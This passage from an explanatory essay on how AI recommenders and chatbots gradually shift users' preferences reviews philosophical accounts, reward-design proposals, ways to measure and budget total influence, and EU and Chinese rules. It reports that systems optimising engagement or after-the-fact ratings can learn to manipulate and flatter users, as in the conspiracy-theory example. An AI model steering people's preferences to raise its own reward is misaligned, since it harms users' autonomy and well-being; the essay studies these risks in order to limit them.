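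Asking the person both before and after the change can also fail, as a case from Pettigrew shows. A man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value being a parent at 12 and being childless at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet he would end up with a life he values very little. With three-quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying childless scores 120, because his values then don't change. Pettigrew's test requires the weighted scores to favour a nudge both before and after it, so a nudge towards adopting fails.

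Some people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. They may resemble that man. They might prefer the chatbot to the alternatives in both January and December and still be worse off by their own standards.

The main weakness of the method is that a strong enough change in preference can outweigh the scores of all the person's other selves. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 if he adopted. Even with three-quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood wins by 38 to 12, and Pettigrew accepts that a nudge towards it would be legitimate. If Nora's chatbot made her so attached that she scored her new life at 30 instead of 9, drifting would win unless her January self had more than 81% of the weight. A company could therefore improve its chatbot's result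 by making users more attached to it. It is also unclear how anyone would establish that a score of 30 in December means the same as a 30 in January.

The weights are hard to discover as well, and many people have never set them. Pettigrew thinks a government needs strong evidence of how such people would set their weights before it may nudge them. Otherwise it could shape its citizens' goals to suit itself. He says the objection may extend to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. A company whose chatbot is a person's main confidant could well qualify, though Pettigrew doesn't discuss that case.

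### Preferences about preferences

A person may want an outside influence to change their preferences gradually. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He knows that if he spends more time with his friend Gail, his preferences will slowly move towards hers. If he does this and it works, it would be odd to say that Gail had wronged him.

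Giang has a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences can separate a welcome shift from an unwelcome one. They distinguish several kinds. Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. Someone may also want her tastes to change in the future. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care about how their preferences change, and most are happy for this to happen through learning and experience but not through manipulation. Franklin and colleagues similarly distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

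Ashton and Franklin therefore reject designs that hold people to the path they would have followed without the recommender. Such a design would block Giang's change along with the unwelcome ones, and they think trapping people in preferences they want to lose also harms them. An influence budget that counted every shift alike would have the same problem.

They suggest that a recommender could tell people how an item is likely to change their preferences and ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right. To address drift, the recommender would have to ask about the total change, for example whether Nora minds her interest in cooking roughly doubling by the summer, because she would reasonably agree to each video.

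Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around this by changing people's meta-preferences first. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody knows how hard they are to change. A company could record Nora's meta-preferences in January, before the influence begins, and keep using them. But that would hold her to her old answer even if she had since changed her mind for good reasons. A serious illness can change what people want to want, for example. Friedman's example of the obedient wife also suggests that a meta-preference can be the least independent preference a person has.

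### Systems that can change how people score them

AI developers usually train a system to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study cases where the scores come from a person the system can change. In their model, a person's state includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each possible state has its own reward function. The system's actions can move her from one state to another.

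Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who hates the idea of seeing conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer. Showing them to him scores −100 the first time and +100 every time after that. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur is ahead by the third showing, so it learns to convert him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the scores aren't enough to determine whether this is wrong, because influence with the same scores may look good in a different situation. For example, Bob might be a patient who hates the first session of physiotherapy and is grateful for the rest.

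They compare eight objectives that developers could give such a system and find a fault in each. The table applies the objectives to Nora, treating the scores from the start as monthly scores over one year. It assumes that if she drifts, January's standards apply in the first month and December's in the other eleven.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Nora's drift | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Favoured, 102 to 96 | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
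| Final reward | Hers at the end, for the whole year | Favoured, 108 to 96 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Hers in January | Rejected, 36 to 96 | It can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Rejected, 36 to 96 if her baseline stays level | The system can't help her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Ruled out | Little may be left for the system to do |
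| Myopic reward | Hers at the present step only | Rejected at the first step, 3 to 8 | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One standard that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on the standard | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state she could reach | Ruled out, because January Nora objects | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

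The real-time result depends on how far ahead the system plans. Drifting loses five points in the first month and gains one in each later month, so it produces a net gain only over more than six months. A system trained on three-month totals would leave Nora's preference alone. A short horizon doesn't solve the problem in general, though, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

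Carroll and colleagues argue that real systems already optimise objectives similar to some of these. Recommenders that maximise total engagement come close to optimising real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. That could explain why such training sometimes produces flattery.

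How safe initial reward is depends on the starting date. A system that consults only January Nora has nothing to gain from winning over December Nora. But if a company installs the system after she has drifted, it starts with her December standards and will try to keep her that way. Initial reward can also push people away from their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, while he scores every later step at −10.

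ParetoUD is the group's own proposal. The system may act only in ways that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, it picks an action that no alternative could improve on for one version without being worse for another. This allows beneficial influence, such as teaching someone a skill that every version of her would be glad to have. But it also gives every version a veto, including versions that only a bad influence could bring about, so in most disputed cases the system can do nothing. For example, a system designed to protect Bob from conspiracy theories would have to satisfy the believer he might have become.

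Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between systems that are too cautious to be very useful and systems whose designers have decided which influences are acceptable. They add that people manage to help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it. A person in their model can score what the system does but can't directly score being changed from one state to another, a limitation that connects the model to Ashton and Franklin's work. Adding such scores would let January Nora object to the drift itself and let Giang welcome his.

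### The verdicts on Nora's year

The verdicts depend on facts the scores don't include. Suppose Nora's friends still live nearby and would be glad to hear from her. She now sees them once a month instead of once a week. Her work and health are fine. In January she said she hoped to become closer to her friends that year, and in December, after thinking it over, she approves of how things turned out.

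| Account | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Not sour grapes, because her friends were available | Her friends became hard to reach first |
| Khader | Probably acceptable, because she still has some company | She became isolated |
| Bruckner | Acceptable, because she approves on reflection | She had doubts when she thought about it |
| Pettigrew | Bad for her, unless her earlier selves have less than a sixth of the weight | She became much more attached to her new life |
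| Ashton and Franklin | Unwelcome, because she wanted to be closer to her friends | She had hoped to rely on them less |
| Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD | Ruled out, because her January self objects | Her January self would have been indifferent |

The drift is a fault only on the accounts that give weight to Nora's judgement in January. Only that judgement was formed without the chatbot's influence, so it is better evidence than her December judgement of whether the influence was welcome. This is a good reason to find out what people want before they start using a system for hours a week.

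January Nora had never confided in a chatbot, so she may have been wrong about what it was like, just as many people in Shi and colleagues' experiments underestimated how supportive an AI would be. If accurate information would have removed her objection, much of her change of mind was learning. December Nora's knowledge is incomplete too, because she has seen little of her friends for months. She could spend the next month seeing them every week without using the chatbot, then decide again. If she still preferred the chatbot, her approval would deserve more weight than it does now. If she found that she had missed her friends, her own experience, rather than somebody else's idea of a good life, would give her a reason to distrust her December judgement.

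## Measuring and limiting the total influence

Nora might learn which life she prefers by spending a month without the chatbot, but she wouldn't learn how much it has changed her. For that she would need to know her baseline, meaning what she would prefer now if she had never used it. A company can estimate a baseline only for a large group, by giving a new feature to some people at random and withholding it from others for months.

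### Keeping some people off a feature

Suppose a company is about to add a writing assistant to its email program. It picks two groups of users at random, surveys both, and switches the assistant on for only one. Six months later it surveys both groups again. The difference between their average answers is an estimate of the shift the assistant induced.

The company has to start measuring before anyone has the assistant, because taking a feature away from its regular users may show no effect even if the feature changed them earlier, as the X experiment suggests.

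The survey should also take place outside the email program and a few days after people last used the assistant, because otherwise their answers may reflect its latest suggestions. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people for a preference can itself influence how it forms, so a random part of each group could skip the first survey. If the gap between the groups is about the same with and without that survey, it did little to distort the comparison.

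The company could then switch the assistant off for a random half of its users and survey them one, three and twelve months later to see whether the shift fades steadily or partly lasts. The comparison group supplies the baseline, so it has to stay off the assistant until the last survey, a year and a half in total.

Some of those people will use a rival's assistant in the meantime. If 20% do, and the rival's assistant has the same effect, the measured difference is 80% of the real one. People may also read emails that the company's own assistant helped to write, in which case the company would do better to assign whole offices at random.

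To find out which part of a product causes a shift, Li and colleagues suggest varying one feature, such as whether a chatbot has a memory, and keeping the rest similar.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the shift, d, in standard deviations:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Detecting the 0.034 SD shift in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion would take about 13,600 people per group.

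Adjusting for each person's answer to an earlier survey greatly reduces the number of people needed per group, because the earlier answers account for much of the variation in the final ones. If the earlier and final answers have a correlation of c, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − c². With a correlation of 0.9, that factor is 0.19, and about 2,600 people per group are enough. With a correlation of 0.8, about 4,900 are needed.

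A correlation of 0.9 over several months is hard to reach with a single question. If answers differ only because of noise, and one question has a correlation of 0.6, averaging six similar questions raises it to 0.9. But preferences themselves also change over months, and averaging more questions can't remove that change.

A study must also recruit enough people to allow for dropout. If it loses 60% of its participants, roughly as the 28-day chatbot trial did, it needs 6,500 people at the start to get 2,600 complete answers.

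Follow-up measurements need even more people. If 40% of a 0.034 SD shift remains after a month, detecting the remainder takes 6.25 times as many people, or about 16,000 per group even with a correlation of 0.9. Few university researchers can recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

According to Li and colleagues, an updated report on the 28-day trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on its outcomes, which weakens the evidence for the small differences in loneliness and dependence between conversation topics. But comparing two groups of about 330 people, roughly the size of the trial's topic groups, can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.22 SD, or 0.13 SD with a correlation of 0.8, so the trial could easily have missed an effect several times larger than 0.034 SD.

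An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions, but even a fairly small experiment can detect them. Suppose an assistant moves half its users 0.3 SD up and the other half 0.3 SD down, regardless of their earlier views. The average stays the same, but if people's earlier and later answers would otherwise have a correlation of 0.9, the SD of the part of their later answers that their earlier answers don't predict rises from 0.44 to 0.53. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 200 people per group are enough to detect that increase. Any experiment big enough to measure a small average shift could therefore check for opposite shifts without recruiting more people.

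### Predicting a shift before release

An experiment can measure a shift in people's preferences only after it has happened. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating the shift beforehand from usage logs, then training the recommender system to avoid it.

One method starts with records of the lists that users saw and the items they picked. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. Researchers can't check that estimate directly, so they train the network so that its estimate, combined with a rule linking preferences to choices, predicts her next pick. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have it produce a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to her history and estimate her preferences again. Repeating this many times forecasts where the preferences of a whole group of users would end up.

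Carroll and colleagues name a few paths that preferences could take and that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, rather than trying to define a bad shift. They treat any large departure from these paths as suspect. In one safe shift, preferences stay as they were at the start. In another, preferences change as they would if the recommender showed random items, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

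The departure depends on how much the user would like her own choices if she had followed a trusted path. Suppose the videos Nora picks in December score 9 by her December tastes, 3 by her January tastes, and 4 by the tastes that random lists would have given her. Her choices are then 6 points away from the first trusted path and 5 points away from the second. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of the three scores, which is 16 here. A feed that scored 7, 6 and 6 would rank higher, with a total of 19, although Nora would enjoy it less at the time.

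The researchers tested the idea on simulated users over ten steps. The table shows the total scores when the recommenders trained directly on those users. (The sums differ slightly from their parts because of rounding.)

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-list preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
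| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender satisfied its users most, but their choices had negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but few companies would agree, since engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

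A real company wouldn't know the rules by which its users' preferences change, so the researchers also trained recommenders using only the network's forecasts. The penalised recommender still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The forecasts ranked the two correctly but made the unpenalised one look better than it was, putting its sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value. A company that used these forecasts to check a system against a fixed limit could therefore have approved one that was well over it.

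The researchers simulated these users and deliberately designed the simulation so that shifting their preferences would be advantageous. They expect real people to be more complicated and to require much more data, from a wider variety of recommenders.

The method also depends heavily on which path is trusted. If that path is just the user's initial preferences, the system would try to keep people as they were, like the recommender that balances its items to keep a taste from changing. Random lists allow for change but aren't neutral. If 40% of a catalogue is football, random lists will be about 40% football, and someone might come to like it. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who knew the whole catalogue and fully controlled how their tastes developed, but nobody can collect data from such people. A group of users without access to the feature would often be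 a better baseline than random lists, and could also be used to check the forecasts.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on the total, which they call an influence budget. At each time t, you compare the preferences a person is expected to have under the system with those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy. Call the distance between them Δ(t). The system must satisfy two conditions:

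Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is the budget for the whole period, and δ is a cap that applies throughout. Because the distances are added up over time, a shift uses more of the budget the larger it is and the longer it lasts.

Suppose Nora's budget for a year is 24, with one measurement a month, which allows an average distance of 2 points. An assistant that pushes her 1 point a month uses 18.9 of the budget if 40% of the accumulated effect remains from one month to the next. If 40% of each push instead stays permanently, the assistant exceeds the budget in the tenth month. The budget can distinguish these two assistants, but a limit on single influences can't because their monthly pushes are the same size.

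The budget also has gaps. A shift of 20 points in December alone uses only 20 points of it, even if the shift lasts for years afterwards, while a shift of 2.1 points held all year exceeds it. The cap prevents such a late jump. As written, the cap limits distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. A cap of 3 points would let the system move Nora 3 points in a day or over a year. To limit speed, it would have to compare each month's distance with the previous month's.

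Their formula also takes the distance between two averages. If a system is equally likely to move Nora 20 points up or 20 points down, her expected shift is zero and uses none of the budget. Averaging the distances instead would solve this.

A budget counts a preference shift caused by learning a fact the same as one caused by a trick. Kanwal and Tran address this with a separate rule that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences.

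Checking a budget for each user would require a continuous estimate of what that user wants, and such a profile makes manipulation easier. Li and colleagues warn that safety monitoring mustn't justify unlimited surveillance, and recommend consent, limited storage and collecting as little data as possible. Checking the average effect in a randomised experiment is less intrusive, but the estimate must be precise. Suppose the limit is 2 points, or 0.08 SD on a scale with an SD of 25, and the company surveys 2,450 people per group, with no earlier answers to compare. The margin of error is then about ±0.056 SD. If the assistant's true effect were 0.05 SD, the company would be within the limit but usually unable to show it.

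### Who sets the limit, and who may raise it

Kanwal and Tran leave open the values of B and δ and the choice of baseline, which they say are partly moral decisions. They think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool with small, temporary effects may need no such budget.

A company knows its own product best, but it also has the most to gain from a generous limit. It therefore seems better for a regulator to set default limits, with tighter ones for subjects such as voting and medicine than for film genres, and for an independent party to measure the influence.

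Choosing the baseline gives almost as much power as choosing the budget. If a company compares each year's version with the previous one, five versions that each shift people by 2 points would all pass, even though the total shift is 10 points. The right baseline also varies. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. They also say that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change.

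Limiting each product's influence separately doesn't limit the total. If a user's feed, assistant and chatbot each move her 2 points towards the same view, she has moved 6 points even though every company has stayed within its limit.

Some people will want to be influenced more than the limit allows, such as Giang, who hoped to become more frivolous, or anyone who uses an app to stop smoking. They should consent outside the product and before the influence begins, and their consent should state a direction, a maximum and an end date. For example, Nora could let a music service raise her liking for classical music by up to 20 points by June.

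If the service instead asks her each month to approve 2 more points, she is in the same position as the man with the pain dial, and each request will look harmless. Every renewal should therefore show how far she has moved since January. Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse the whole course of events in retrospect, and that approval counts for more when the person also agreed beforehand.

### What users can do for themselves

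Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest habits that might help people notice and control drift. Before a conversation, users would decide whether to use the chatbot as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. During it, they would ask for the strongest counterargument. If they kept rephrasing the same question, they would treat that as a sign to stop or look for alternatives. Before acting on anything important, they would wait and check with an independent source.

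These habits are sensible, but Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose them without testing them. They also require effort when people feel the least need for it, since a drifting conversation usually feels like it is going well.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings directly in two preregistered studies and found that they help protect people. In one, people received a general warning before an AI tried to persuade them with either facts or emotions. The other compared general with specific warnings and measured how much people's beliefs changed from start to end. These results are more encouraging than those from experiments with writing assistants, where warnings about bias had no detectable effect. People may find it easier to stay alert to an AI that is arguing with them than to one that is finishing their sentences.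 To limit preference drift, though, a warning would still have to work in the fiftieth conversation, when people may have stopped noticing it.

An app could ask a user 20 questions in January and show her those answers in June. This would let her see how her own views had changed, which a warning can't do. The app should also show how much the views of similar people changed without it. For a single person, though, a gap of 5 points on a 100-point scale could easily be noise.

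Reminders also carry risks. Someone who sees her old answer may feel bound to it, even if she changed her mind for good reasons. In the Swedish experiments, people who saw false versions of their own answers shifted their views towards those versions, so Nora should keep the record herself or leave it with someone who gains nothing by altering it.

A reset clears a recommender's history or a chatbot's memory, but it doesn't undo changes in the person's preferences. In the earlier example with feedback of 0.3, a reset that permanently removed the feedback would only halve Nora's long-run shift, because the direct push would continue. The recommender would also soon relearn her tastes, including the changes it had caused. A reset probably works best with a break long enough for the shift to fade.

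Showing people more opposing views can backfire as a remedy. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues in which such exposure on social media increased polarisation. For chatbots, Li and colleagues prefer responses that fit the problem, such as asking the user whether an old assumption about her still holds. They also want people to be able to report a harmful pattern without having to point to one offending sentence.

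### What the EU's AI Act says about accumulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in certain cases. The ban applies only if the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

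The article doesn't mention accumulation, but in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the article, significant harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, go further, though they aren't binding. They say that psychological harms may build up without being immediately apparent, and give the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. The cumulative effects of several actions count when authorities judge how severe a harm is. Short-term and reversible effects might count for less, "unless they occur frequently". This departs from the reversibility test by recognising that frequent effects can matter even if each is reversible.

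However, this flexibility applies only to the harm. The guidelines require a substantial impact for behaviour to count as distorted, and they exclude "a minor influence". They accept that a combination of techniques can have a compound effect, but it's unclear whether an authority could add up a year of minor influences of the same kind and treat the total as substantial.

Suppose Nora's assistant covertly shifts her view of the carbon tax by 0.83 SD in a year. The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended this, since the guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques by themselves. But the ban also requires significant harm to someone's health, property or finances, and supporting a tax harms none of these, so it probably doesn't apply here. There would be a much stronger case for applying it to a chatbot that gradually left her isolated and distressed.

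The Act doesn't require companies to run long experiments to test for cumulative effects. The guidelines encourage providers to take preventive measures, such as transparency and user controls. Under the guidelines, it also matters whether providers could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This gives companies some reason to look for cumulative effects, but it may also give them a reason to avoid learning about them.

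The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable six months later. About a year after it took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which describes responsibility for enforcement as spread across many national authorities.

### Feeds without profiling, and companion chatbots

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests. A chronological feed can meet this requirement. The article doesn't require platforms to make this version the default or to find out whether switching to it reverses an earlier shift. If what happened on X is typical, switching may not reverse the shift.

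Other parts of the same law are more useful for measuring total influence. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including effects on public debate, elections and mental well-being. It largely lets them choose the methods, so a company can comply without running a year-long test that withholds a feature from some users. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study such risks, which could give them the long-term records they need.

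China's rules for human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 that would have barred companies from designing these services to replace social contact or create dependence, and required them to watch for signs of dependence and step in. The draft comes closer than either European law to treating a gradual change in the user as the company's responsibility. Its most concrete rule was a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Nora could come to prefer the chatbot to her friends over 200 half-hour conversations in a year without ever seeing that reminder.
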